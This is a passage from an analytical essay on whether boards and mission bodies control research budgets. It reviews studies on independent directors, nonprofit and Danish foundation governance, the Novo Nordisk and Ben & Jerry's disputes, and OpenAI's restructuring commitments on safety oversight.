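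A drawback of the measure is that it partly reflects how many independent directors a company has, and companies with few of them may differ in other ways. If three committees have three seats each and five independent directors share the nine seats as evenly as possible, four of them must sit on two committees, and the board counts as intensive. Ten independent directors could fill the same seats without anyone serving on two committees. Companies also have a good deal of freedom in assigning committee seats, so a board that expects trouble might both watch management more closely and cut research.

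Even if the effect is real, it is hard to apply to a mission-controlled lab, because these studies define risk as the chance that a project will fail commercially. A large training run that uses a proven method may be a safe investment and still produce a dangerous model, while unusual safety research may be harmless but very likely to fail. A board that made executives more cautious about commercial risk could therefore get more of these training runs and less of the safety research.

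### What independent boards patent

Balsmeier and colleagues come closest to studying the kinds of research that companies do, and not just how much. Patents make this possible because each belongs to a field of technology and cites earlier patents. Researchers can see whether a company is entering new fields, and they use the number of later patents that cite a patent as a rough measure of its influence.

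Companies that moved to independent boards after the regulatory changes obtained more patents, made more claims in them and received more citations in total. They also concentrated on more crowded and familiar areas of technology. Most of the extra citations went to incremental patents with a moderate number of citations. Riskier research would be expected to produce more patents with either no citations or very many, but the number of patents in each group did not change significantly.

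This is probably the best statistical evidence that boards influence how research money is allocated within the total, because the results of R&D changed without a detectable change in spending. Directors probably did not choose the patents. Executives who expected closer scrutiny may have moved staff to work that would produce results to show at the next review. Or they may simply have filed more patents on the same research, in which case the change would partly reflect filing practices.

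If executives did shift the research, the finding fits the field studies, in which directors rarely pick projects but managers propose different ones depending on who will judge them. It also suggests that the research may not change in the way directors wanted. A board that asked for more safety research might get more papers on well-understood problems, because those papers are easy to count.

*The bright side of co-opted boards* studies directors who joined after the current chief executive took office and might therefore feel some loyalty to them. It reports that each additional director of this kind is associated with 0.19 more patents a year at a typical company, with independent directors accounting for most of the effect. This fits the view that executives innovate more under a friendly board. But the association may also arise because successful innovators tend to keep their jobs,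 and the longer a chief executive stays, the more directors will have joined after them.

### Directors who represent someone other than shareholders

Independent directors normally serve shareholders, while a mission body appoints directors for a different purpose. The closest parallel to these mission-appointed directors in the statistical studies is directors who represent employees or lenders.

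Adams and colleagues describe two studies of employees' influence. In 2006, Faleye and other co-authors found that listed companies controlled by labour invested less in long-term assets and took fewer risks. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid studied Germany, where employees elect some members of the supervisory board. Companies whose employees had half the seats traded at a 31% discount to those whose employees had a third, and had higher payrolls. German law generally requires equal representation only at larger companies, so the two groups also tended to differ in size.

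Similarly, companies with a director from a bank that lends to them tend to have less debt overall, which is consistent with the banker discouraging loans from rival lenders that would put the bank's money at greater risk.

These studies suggest that a group with seats on the board can shift a company's money toward its own goals, which is more encouraging for a mission body than the research on independent directors. But employees and bankers know what they want and can check the payroll or the debt to see whether they got it. A worker on a supervisory board can also ask colleagues what is happening in the factory, and a bank has its own records of the loan. Trustees who want AI development to go well for humanity have no figure comparable to payroll or debt to check.

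Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of companies choosing their boards, because the experimenter assigns the roles. Ann Gillette and colleagues had participants act as informed insiders and uninformed outsiders who decided together on projects. Outsider-controlled boards tended to produce the most efficient results. Two-tiered boards, in which one body supervises another, were too conservative. A trust or nonprofit above a company's board creates a similar structure, though if it only elects directors, it takes no part in choosing projects.

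### Boards and the dismissal of chief executives

The evidence is firmer on hiring and firing. In *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988), Michael Weisbach compared boards with more than 60% outside members to boards with less than 40%. Chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results when outsiders dominated the board. This could still reflect selection, since directors who value a reputation for vigilance may prefer to join companies that already hold their executives to account.

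In *Board Structure and Monitoring*, Guo and Masulis (2015) used the 2003 stock exchange rules to separate the two explanations. They followed 1,231 companies from 1996 to 2009 and classified 442 of the 1,902 chief executive departures as forced. In 2001, a quarter of the companies lacked a majority of independent directors and 69% lacked a fully independent nominating committee. They matched these companies with similar ones in the same industry that already complied with the rules. They excluded dismissals for breaking the law or company rules, to study how boards respond to poor performance.

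To show the size of the effect, Guo and Masulis consider a company whose performance drops from the 75th percentile to the 25th. For share prices, this is a drop from 23% above the market to 20% below it. The figures in the table are percentage points.

| What the company lacked in 2001 | Measure of performance | Rise in chance of dismissal before the rules | Additional rise after the rules, relative to compliant companies |
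|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of independent directors | Share price | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Majority of independent directors | Operating profit | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Independent nominating committee | Share price | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Independent nominating committee | Operating profit | 0.65 | 2.1 |

In every row, the additional effect is larger than the original one. These changes are large, given that boards forced out only about 2% of chief executives in an average year. Rules on audit and compensation committees had no significant effect. This makes it less likely that the results simply reflect general concern about governance after the scandals, which should have shown up for those committees too.

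The result for nominating committees is the most relevant to a mission body because it concerns who picks the directors. It held even at companies with a majority of independent directors, and it was stronger where the chief executive had sat on the committee. Effects attributed to board composition in earlier studies may partly have come from how directors were chosen, since 95% of the companies without an independent majority also lacked an independent nominating committee. A trust or nonprofit that selects directors itself goes further than the 2003 rules, which left the choice of candidates to the existing independent directors.

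The study has weaknesses. The companies that had to change their boards were on average smaller, with more volatile share prices, and matching can correct only for differences that researchers can observe. Dismissals are also rare. About 300 companies lacked an independent majority, and at the sample's average rate they would have forced out only about thirty chief executives in the five years after the rules took effect. The result for operating profit in these companies is statistically weaker than the one for share prices. A study of executive pay based on the same reform also gives reason for caution. When other researchers reanalysed Vidhi Chhaochharia and Yaniv Grinstein's results, they found that board independence had no effect on total pay.

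Studies using several different methods link outside directors to the dismissal of chief executives after poor results. British companies became more likely to make such dismissals after adopting a voluntary code that called for more outside directors. Anzhela Knyazeva, Diana Knyazeva and Masulis found a similar link by using differences in how many qualified directors live near a company's headquarters. Studies of R&D do not agree to the same extent, so the evidence that boards influence who leads a company is considerably stronger than the evidence that they influence what it funds.

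All of these studies measure poor performance by share prices or profits. They show that independent directors are more willing to remove a chief executive who disappoints investors. They offer no evidence that directors would remove one who made plenty of money while neglecting a mission.

### How much depends on the manager

A board that can choose the leader also has power over research if different leaders fund different things. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003), which tracked top managers as they moved between companies, provides the best-known evidence that they do.

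Suppose a company normally spends 5% of its revenue on research, but spends 7% while a certain manager is in charge. The manager may have caused the increase, or it may have been a good time for research in that business. If she then moves to a company that normally spends 2% and its spending rises to 4%, she is more likely to be the cause. Bertrand and Schoar estimated each manager's personal effect after allowing for each company's usual behaviour. They concluded that these effects explained a significant part of the differences in companies' investment, financial and organisational practices, and described the patterns as differences in managerial style.

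However, managers do not move between companies at random. A board that has already decided to expand research may look for a manager who has done it before. Her arrival and the higher spending would then both result from the board's decision, but in the statistics the increase would look like her effect on the company. The same difficulty affects a 2002 study by Vincent Barker and George Mueller. *Managerial Style* reports their finding that chief executives' characteristics explained a significant share of the variation in R&D spending, even after controlling for the industry and the company.

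A more damaging criticism came twenty years after the original paper. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to replicate it using measures that included R&D spending and generally found weaker effects. They then shuffled the data so that managers' periods in office no longer matched their real careers. If the method measured style, the effects should have largely disappeared, but they were generally as strong as in the real data.

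A likely reason is that spending tends to stay high or low for several years at a time, so any label attached to a run of such years, even the name of a manager who was not there, will seem to explain part of the spending. The failure of this test means that the best-known statistical evidence for managers' personal influence on R&D is unreliable. It does not prove that leaders are interchangeable, which would be surprising. It is fairly well established that boards influence who leads, but not how much a different leader would change the research.

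### What an R&D total leaves out

Suppose an AI lab spends $10 billion a year on research and cuts safety research from 10% of that to 2%, moving the money to new products. Safety researchers lose $800 million a year, but a study of the kind described here would record no effect, because the lab's total R&D spending has not changed.

Patents provide more detail, but they are a poor guide to safety work. A team that publishes its methods for other labs to use may have no patents to count. If it does patent a method, citation counts show how often later inventors built on it, not how much it reduced the danger from AI systems. Neither figure shows how computing power is split between training new models and testing existing ones.

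The samples are also a poor match for mission-controlled labs. Almost all consist of listed companies, where most directors answer to shareholders. The 2003 exchange rules on independent boards and nominating committees exempted companies in which one person, group or firm held most of the votes. A lab where a nonprofit or trust chooses most of the directors resembles those exempt companies more than the ones that had to change.

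## What nonprofits and foundation-owned firms show

Charities and foundation-owned firms resemble mission-controlled labs more than most of the listed companies in the statistical studies do. Each has a body at the top that answers to no shareholders, and many have lasted for decades. If Fama and Jensen are right, the usual division of roles between boards and executives should also hold in these organizations.

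### Nonprofit boards and their chief executives

In 2005 the Urban Institute, an American research organisation, sent a questionnaire to the chief executives of a random sample of US charities with annual receipts of at least $25,000. It received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%. The chief executives rated how active their boards were in various tasks and how well the boards did them. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower 2007) reports the results.

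| Task | Boards rated "very active" | Boards rated only fair or poor |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the chief executive (where there is a paid one) | 54% | 26% |
| Financial oversight | 52% | 18% |
| Setting policy | 52% | 21% |
| Planning for the future | 44% | 30% |
| Monitoring programmes | 32% | 29% |
| Raising funds | 29% | 51% |
| Monitoring the board's own performance | 17% | 51% |

The boards were most active in overseeing overall finances and the chief executive, and much less active in individual programmes. This is roughly what Fama and Jensen predict, but the list of tasks has no separate entry for setting the budget, so "financial oversight" could mean anything from rewriting the budget to glancing at the accounts.

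Fama and Jensen also expect boards to monitor results, but the survey found that about a quarter of boards were not even somewhat active in monitoring programmes. It also found that 26% did not check at least once every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission. The true figures may be worse, since Ostrower warns that respondents tend to choose answers that make their organisations look good.

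About two-thirds of these charities spent less than $500,000 a year, and only 2% spent more than $40 million. In a small charity without paid staff, such as a food bank, board members may also do the daily work, so there is little separation between proposing decisions and approving them. Boards of larger charities were generally more active in internal work, such as financial oversight and planning, and less active in external work, such as fundraising. An AI lab that spends billions is far outside this size range, so the averages in the table are a poor guide to how its board would work.

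After allowing for size and other differences between the charities in the survey, Ostrower found that boards with a paid chief executive were less active in monitoring programmes and raising funds, but more active in financial oversight, evaluating the chief executive and acting as a sounding board for management. She concludes that a professional chief executive takes over more of the organisation's direct work while the board turns to overseeing that person. So charities seem to divide work between the board and the executive as soon as they have a full-time executive.

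The survey also gives some support for keeping insiders off the board. Boards on which the chief executive was a voting member were less active in overseeing finances and setting policy. Boards that recruited friends of existing members were less active in nearly everything. But passive boards may be more likely to give the chief executive a vote and recruit friends in the first place.

### Companies controlled by foundations

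Most charities in the survey ran services rather than businesses that compete for customers and capital. Foundations in northern Europe do control such businesses. In Denmark, they control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations, including the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

A founder usually gives the shares to a foundation late in life and, under Danish law, cannot take them back. The foundation's directors generally choose their own successors, although the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of Carlsberg's foundation. Directors receive a fixed fee and cannot lose their seats to a takeover. The state can replace them only for gross violations, which do not include running the company badly. Agency theory gives strong reason to expect such companies to do badly.

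They do not. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, review studies showing that foundation-owned firms are on average about as profitable as others. They also give three reasons for caution:

- Foreign buyers often take the most profitable ordinary companies off the Danish stock exchange, which removes them from the comparison.
- Foundations find it hard to raise new capital, so their companies may invest only in the very best projects. That gives a high average return but not necessarily the highest total profit.
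- Small foundation-owned firms tend to do worse than comparable companies, and large ones better.

Tax law helps explain why founders set up foundations, but it has no obvious effect on profits decades later. Directors' desire to impress future employers cannot explain the profits either, because the average foundation director is 64.

Hansmann and Thomsen therefore looked at differences among the foundations themselves. In an earlier version of the study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), they called the important difference "managerial distance", the extent to which a foundation has an identity separate from its company's. If a foundation owns all of a company's shares and meets at the company's headquarters, its directors will tend to see the business as the managers see it. If it meets in another city and outsiders trade a third of the shares, its directors have less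 contact with the managers and a public price to compare with the managers' account. Hansmann and Thomsen call such directors "virtual owners", because they face decisions in roughly the same form as a real owner would.

They combined several features of each foundation's structure into a single score. One is how much of the company's stock, if any, trades on an exchange. Others relate to geographical distance and outside shareholdings, which an earlier study of multinational companies had linked to better returns on subsidiaries' investments. The first version covered 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. The 2018 version covers 110 and renames the score the "Foundation Governance Index". In both, companies whose foundations scored higher were more profitable, and the result held under a range of checks.

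Companies may be able to afford a separate foundation office or attract outside shareholders because they are already profitable. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that the differences among foundations come largely from outside causes rather than the companies' success, but they urge caution in interpreting the results.

Hansmann and Thomsen offer two explanations for the pattern. Distance may keep managers from winning over the foundation's directors, which is close to Fama and Jensen's argument for having different people propose and approve decisions. Or it may lead the directors to identify with the founder, whose charter gives them the goal of keeping the company successful. Hansmann and Thomsen think only the second can explain why foundation-owned firms do so well, though their data cannot clearly separate the two.

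The choice between these explanations matters for a mission-controlled lab. If directors take on whatever role the charter gives them, distance might make the trustees of an AI lab more devoted to safety. If distance works because it makes directors rely on accounts and share prices, it might make the trustees more devoted to profit. The Danish data cannot show which explanation is right, because in most of these foundations, following the founder's wishes also means pursuing the company's profit.

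*The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Ørberg, 2025) distinguishes nonprofits that control a company to fund a separate charitable purpose from those that control a company to keep its own business faithful to a mission. A foundation that sells beer to pay for science belongs to the first group and has little reason to interfere with the brewing. A nonprofit that wants AI to be safe belongs to the second, because its mission concerns the company's own work.

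Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, are more willing to treat such organisations together. They argue that a shared purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve in other firms, which would explain why nonprofit businesses thrive in industries from brewing to AI. In *Is It Really About Purpose?* (2025), Eldar and Ørberg reply that such accounts often oversimplify what nonprofit control is for. Eldar and Ørberg's distinction is more useful on the narrow question of who allocates resources, because the success of a foundation that needs dividends is weak evidence about how a foundation that may have to give them up will perform.

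### Patience is not the same as control over projects

Supporters of foundation ownership usually stress its long-term outlook. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, by Steen Thomsen and co-authors, provides good evidence for this. Foundation-owned firms replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

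Such an index does not show how much a company spent on research or which research it funded. A patient owner widens the range of projects that executives can sensibly propose, but the executives still have to choose among them. For example, a research chief has more reason to suggest a drug that will take fifteen years to develop if nobody is likely to sell the company in year six.

The low turnover of managers is also ambiguous, since it may reflect patience with good managers after a bad year or reluctance to remove poor ones. Longer survival is partly a matter of definition, because many other companies stop counting as survivors when they are taken over, and a foundation can prevent this by refusing to sell.

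Patience would be valuable to an AI lab if safety research is slow to produce results, but patience alone would not stop executives from using the extra years to develop products.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk is an example of how a foundation acts when it loses patience. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) lists four aims of the Novo Nordisk Foundation. One is to provide a stable basis for the commercial and research activities of Novo Nordisk and related companies. The others are to support medical research, research hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social purposes.

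By 2025 the company was losing ground in the American market for obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen steeply. It replaced its chief executive that summer and announced about 9,000 job cuts in September. In October the chair, Helge Lund, and the six other independent directors said they would leave because they could not agree with the Foundation about who should sit on the board. The directors wanted to add some new skills while keeping some continuity, but the Foundation wanted a larger change. In November the shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen as chair, with the Foundation's votes deciding the result. He already chaired the Foundation and had once been the company's chief executive.

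The Foundation thus decided who would supervise the executives, but it did not publish a list of drugs to develop or a new division of the research budget. Management made a large research decision that autumn, before the old directors had left. As part of the new chief executive's restructuring, the company stopped its work on cell therapies, including a possible treatment for type 1 diabetes, a disease close to the centre of the Foundation's purposes.

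The chair's private influence is harder to observe. A chair who used to run the company is far better placed to influence its research than a part-time outsider, and executives will probably consider his views before they propose anything. The appointment also reduces managerial distance, since one person now leads both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen's findings suggest that this is a drawback, although a foundation that thinks its company is in trouble may reasonably prefer a chair who knows the business, even with less distance.

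The episode shows that a foundation can replace most of a board within weeks, but not that it would do so for a mission that conflicts with profit. Fried and Reiter discuss the Foundation's aims but not the events of 2025. They argue that the Foundation's interests are close to those of other investors because it needs the company's dividends to pay for its grants. Its intervention after a commercial setback fits that view.

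### Where a separate body does choose the research

The same foundation also funds research outside the company, and it takes a direct part in allocating that money because the money is its own. Large medical funders do this on a much bigger scale. The best-known example is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where people who do not manage the laboratories have long chosen the projects.

When a university scientist applies for an NIH grant, a panel made up mostly of scientists from other institutions scores the application against many others. An advisory council reviews the panel's work, and the director of the relevant NIH institute makes the final decision. The university employs the scientist and runs the building, but it cannot simply give the grant to a colleague it prefers.

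Even here, the people with specific knowledge make the proposals. Unlike corporate boards, funders approve individual projects, and several conditions make this workable. The reviewers work in the same field, so they can judge a method as well as a budget. They compare many applications, whereas the Israeli boards almost always saw one option. A grant lasts for years and is fairly independent of other grants, so nobody has to revise the whole portfolio every week. Later reviewers can also check published results.

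The procedure is slow, and critics have long complained that panels prefer cautious projects to bold ones. An AI lab would have further difficulties because it moves chips between teams in days, and many of the people who could judge its experiments work for it or for a rival. A panel would fit safety research better than product research because a lab can show outsiders more of its safety work. A mission body could set aside a fixed pool of computing power for such research and let a panel award it. The body would need to own the pool or have a contract that prevented executives from taking it back.

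### Mission rights without the money at Ben & Jerry's

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen to a mission body that has neither. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to leave some powers with an independent board. Directors who chose their own successors held nine of the eleven seats, and Unilever filled the other two. Fried and Reiter describe the division of powers in detail.

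| Decision | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| Preserving the social mission and the brand's integrity | Independent board |
| Blocking uses of the trademark that would damage the brand's integrity | Independent board |
| Dividing up charitable donations | Independent board |

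The agreement divided decisions mainly by subject, not by step as in Fama and Jensen's theory, and many decisions belong to more than one subject. Closing a factory is an operational decision, but it may also harm the town that the social mission is supposed to help. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a lawsuit the board later filed, the board objected on mission grounds and Unilever dropped the plan. If that is accurate, the board changed a substantial decision about resources just by objecting.

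The arrangement broke down over Israel. In July 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee, because it did not want the ice cream sold in the West Bank. Unilever opposed the decision. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the public announcement saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The staff who ran the website reported to him. In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank.

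The veto model explains much of this. The board expected its refusal to stop sales, but Unilever found another way to continue them, and the directors liked the result less than the old licence.

The directors sued Unilever, and the two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million over two years to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. An amendment later set the almond purchases at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The directors had to sue to get some money for purposes they favoured, and they soon returned to court, alleging that Unilever was not keeping its promises. In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, and said that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight.

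Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which removed the chair of Ben & Jerry's board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned when Magnum required them to sign its code of conduct. CFO Brew's *Magnum Ice Cream trims Ben & Jerry’s board* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal of serious misconduct, and quotes Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen, who accused Magnum of destroying the social mission it claimed to enhance. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

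The board had some influence for twenty years, perhaps because Unilever wanted to avoid a public fight. Once the fight was public, Unilever could use its control of the chief executive, the trademarks and the money, none of which the board could withhold in return.

### Whether investors should be able to remove the guardians

Fried and Reiter call directors of this kind "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning that they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. By their count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission that sharply conflicts with profit. Bosch and Patagonia have bodies that guard a mission but no outside investors, while the bodies that control Hershey and Novo Nordisk want much the same thing as investors.

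Critics usually say guardians will do too little, because the company needs capital and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody can dismiss them for failing. They may therefore hurt investors and set back their own cause, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their examples are Ben & Jerry's, where sales in Israel became permanent, and OpenAI, where most of the directors who tried to dismiss the chief executive in 2023 lost their seats.

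Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, and the damage to investors in the Ben & Jerry's case is hard to measure. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but the company had also just published disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but many other things could have moved the price in that period. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes, which is a reason to look at how others read the same events, though it does not make the analysis wrong.

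*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) takes almost the opposite view, arguing that a company with a mission is dangerously exposed when its only shareholder is a parent with different motives and too few checks. The failure at Ben & Jerry's is consistent with both views. The directors may have overreached because nobody could remove them, and they may have lost because the owner kept every practical means of carrying out a decision. The second explanation better explains who allocated resources. Directors whom Unilever could dismiss would probably never have started the fight, but they would have had no more say over the company's money.

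Fried and Reiter's remedy is a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors end the guardians' power. Anthropic's trust has a provision of this kind. The threat of a kill switch would discourage guardians from acting unreasonably. Fried and Reiter think investors would be unlikely to use it when humanity was really in danger, partly because they would fear public criticism or government intervention. Investors should also be more willing to invest in a company if they can end a disastrous board's control.

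Fried and Reiter concede that a kill switch weakens the mission by making guardians more likely to do too little. A guardian who must keep investors content is also a weak check on them. Eldar and Ørberg would move the law in the opposite direction, with reforms that prioritize a nonprofit's independence from investors in the company.

If a model were obviously about to cause a catastrophe, investors and guardians would probably agree to stop it, so the switch would do little harm. Guardians matter more when the evidence is mixed, a delay would cost billions, and sensible people disagree about the risk. Investors then have a financial reason to find the guardians unreasonable. Fried told Gioino that he expects guardians to back off if investors really dislike their plans. If they did, an outsider would see no conflict and no use of the switch, and could easily conclude that the two sides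 had agreed all along.

A kill switch would probably affect large, lasting commitments to safety research more than small ones. A large majority of investors is unlikely to unite against the trustees for moving 1% of a lab's computing power to safety research, but might if they moved 30% for several years, because the cost would show up in the company's results long before anyone could tell whether the research had worked. Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one company achieve little if rivals take the opportunities it gives up. This is a strong argument against relying on one lab to refuse dangerous projects, but a weaker one against paying for safety research, since rivals that adopt the published results may become safer too.

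## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic provide

No public document appears to give either lab's mission body control over the research budget. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can stop a release, and it has a contractual claim on some of the company's staff and technology. Anthropic's trust has little power beyond choosing directors, and since the company's stock market listing in November 2026, the trust's position has depended partly on the founders and employees.

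### OpenAI's promises to two states

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who protect the public's interest in charities, spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plans, and OpenAI dropped the plan to end nonprofit oversight. In October 2025 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, retained control of the business, which became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. The foundation also received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

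The fullest public account of the Foundation's rights is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The OpenAI Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares. While it holds them, its board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so other shareholders may also be able to remove them. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacements. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the special shares, and it must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to any change that would end its right to appoint directors.

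The company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission
- sell itself or a material part of its assets
- issue more of the Foundation's special shares
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with some exceptions
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation as holder of the special shares

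These rights protect the Foundation's position and prevent a sale against its wishes, much like the strong protections a well-advised shareholder might negotiate. They do not cover the annual budget, contracts for data centres or the research plan, so OpenAI could double its spending on chips and halve its spending on safety research without triggering any of the six.

### What the safety committee can refuse

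The authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes closer to research, because it covers safety and security practices in the development of models as well as their deployment. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. It can require steps to reduce a danger, and can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk limits.

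The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that directors regularly receive. The chair therefore has better information than most outside overseers. But management still largely decides what goes into the directors' papers, so the chair would probably not learn of a safety project that the head of research had turned down.

OpenAI also promised a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If the company wanted to disband a safety team of 200 people, the committee could perhaps refuse to approve it. But if the company kept the 200 people and tripled the rest of its research staff, the team's share of the staff would fall sharply, and the committee would have no action to refuse. In terms of Romer and Rosenthal's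 veto model, the approval right may preserve last year's number of safety researchers but does not preserve their share.

The power to require mitigations is more flexible, because the published terms do not limit it to changes in the model. The committee might tell the company to test a model for deception on 5,000 chips for a month before releasing it, which would allocate research resources, though only for one product. A five-year programme on methods for controlling future systems is harder to describe as a mitigation, since there is no release to hold back. The committee could refuse other releases until executives agreed to fund the programme, but executives would reasonably object that it was using a power over dangerous models to bargain over the budget.

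### Whether funding research is a safety decision

The directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. The charter of OpenAI's company makes an exception for "safety and security issues", on which directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) benefits all of humanity. The rule also binds members of the SSC. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) considers this rule the most important concession the states obtained. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it had judged the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

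It is unclear whether a decision about how much to spend on safety research counts as a safety and security issue. The wording favours a broad reading, because "issues" covers more than releases and the SSC's remit includes how OpenAI develops models. A lab that assigns too few people and chips to testing has a safety problem, however strict its release rules are.

The broad reading has no obvious limit. A chip serving customers can't run a safety experiment at the same time, so every division of computing power would become a safety issue, and probably the total as well. Directors would have to ignore shareholders in nearly all of the company's most expensive decisions. It is hard to believe that OpenAI and its investors agreed to that in a clause about safety, when they could have simply removed the duty to balance.

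A court would more likely choose a reading between these two. Directors would have to ignore profit when deciding how much testing a particular model needs, or whether a proposed cut would stop the company from following its own safety rules. They could consider profit when deciding how much to spend on longer-term research. This is a guess about what a judge would find reasonable, because neither state's published terms define the phrase.

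Even the broad reading might have only a limited effect on the budget, because the rule restricts directors' reasons and leaves executives to draft the plan. It also allows many commercial arguments. A director can sincerely believe that product revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity would be worse off if a less careful rival took the lead. That director could vote to move chips from safety to products without considering shareholders' interests, and a judge would struggle to tell them from a director who was thinking of the share price. The rule would at least stop executives from openly defending a cut in safety work by saying that investors wanted it.

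Enforcement is mostly up to the state. The only parties to the memorandum are California's attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. A researcher who thinks the budget breaks the rule can complain to the attorney general, but the attorney general might not want to litigate how many chips a safety team needs.

### The Foundation's claim on staff and technology

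The provision closest to resource allocation concerns the Foundation's own work. The memorandum describes an agreement under which the company must supply, without charge, the resources that the Foundation reasonably requires to support its mission, such as advanced research, AI models and the company's employees. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. Delaware's list also mentions access to research, models and staff, but it omits the Foundation's right to settle disagreements.

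This agreement could be the kind of contract a mission body would need to secure its own computing power. Suppose the Foundation decides to study deception in large models and asks for thirty researchers, access to unreleased models and 5,000 chips for a year. The company offers five researchers and no chips. Read literally, the agreement lets the Foundation's board determine that it needs everything it asked for, and requires the company to provide it. The Foundation would then have started a research project and set its budget, which goes well beyond the approving and monitoring that Fama and Jensen expect from the body at the top of an organization.

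The Foundation might get less than this in practice. Computing power is not among the named examples, although the list is open-ended and "resources" is broad. Both sides must act reasonably, and the company would surely say that a request for a tenth of its chips was unreasonable. The Foundation and the company also have the same mission, so almost any research the company does could count as support for the Foundation's mission, which is a reason for a court to interpret "reasonably" rather strictly. The right also covers only what the Foundation needs for its own projects and gives it no say over how the company divides the rest.

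### Directors who sit on both boards

Many of the same people would also be on both sides of a dispute over resources. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. At first, the states required only one Foundation director, the computer scientist and SSC chair Zico Kolter, to stay off the company's board. OpenAI promised a second such director within a year.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer, so OpenAI has met the requirement. All the other Foundation directors may sit on both boards. If the Foundation had eight directors, for example, six of them could decide both what the Foundation needs from the company and what the company can spare.

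On the Foundation's board, those six must further the mission, but on the company's board they must balance it with other interests, except in matters of safety and security. OpenAI must train them every year on the difference. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training, so a company employee helps teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee the company.

An advantage of the overlap is that the people who guard the mission vote on the company's budget and see everything that other directors see. As company directors, they could lawfully raise the alignment team's share of computing power to 20%. The Foundation itself would not have made that decision and would have influenced it only through its choice of directors. Hansmann and Thomsen's results for Danish companies suggest that such closeness also has a drawback.

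Christiano's appointment may matter more for his knowledge than for his independence. Unlike most outside directors, he could probably tell whether a request for 2,000 chips was larger than necessary. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and now advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

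But he has no vote on the company's budget, and neither does Kolter. OpenAI's rules keep two of the people who know most about AI research off the board that approves research spending, to make them independent of it. They can still argue in the meeting, and directors who know less may listen. The result is still odd, and it follows from treating safety as something to check at release.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

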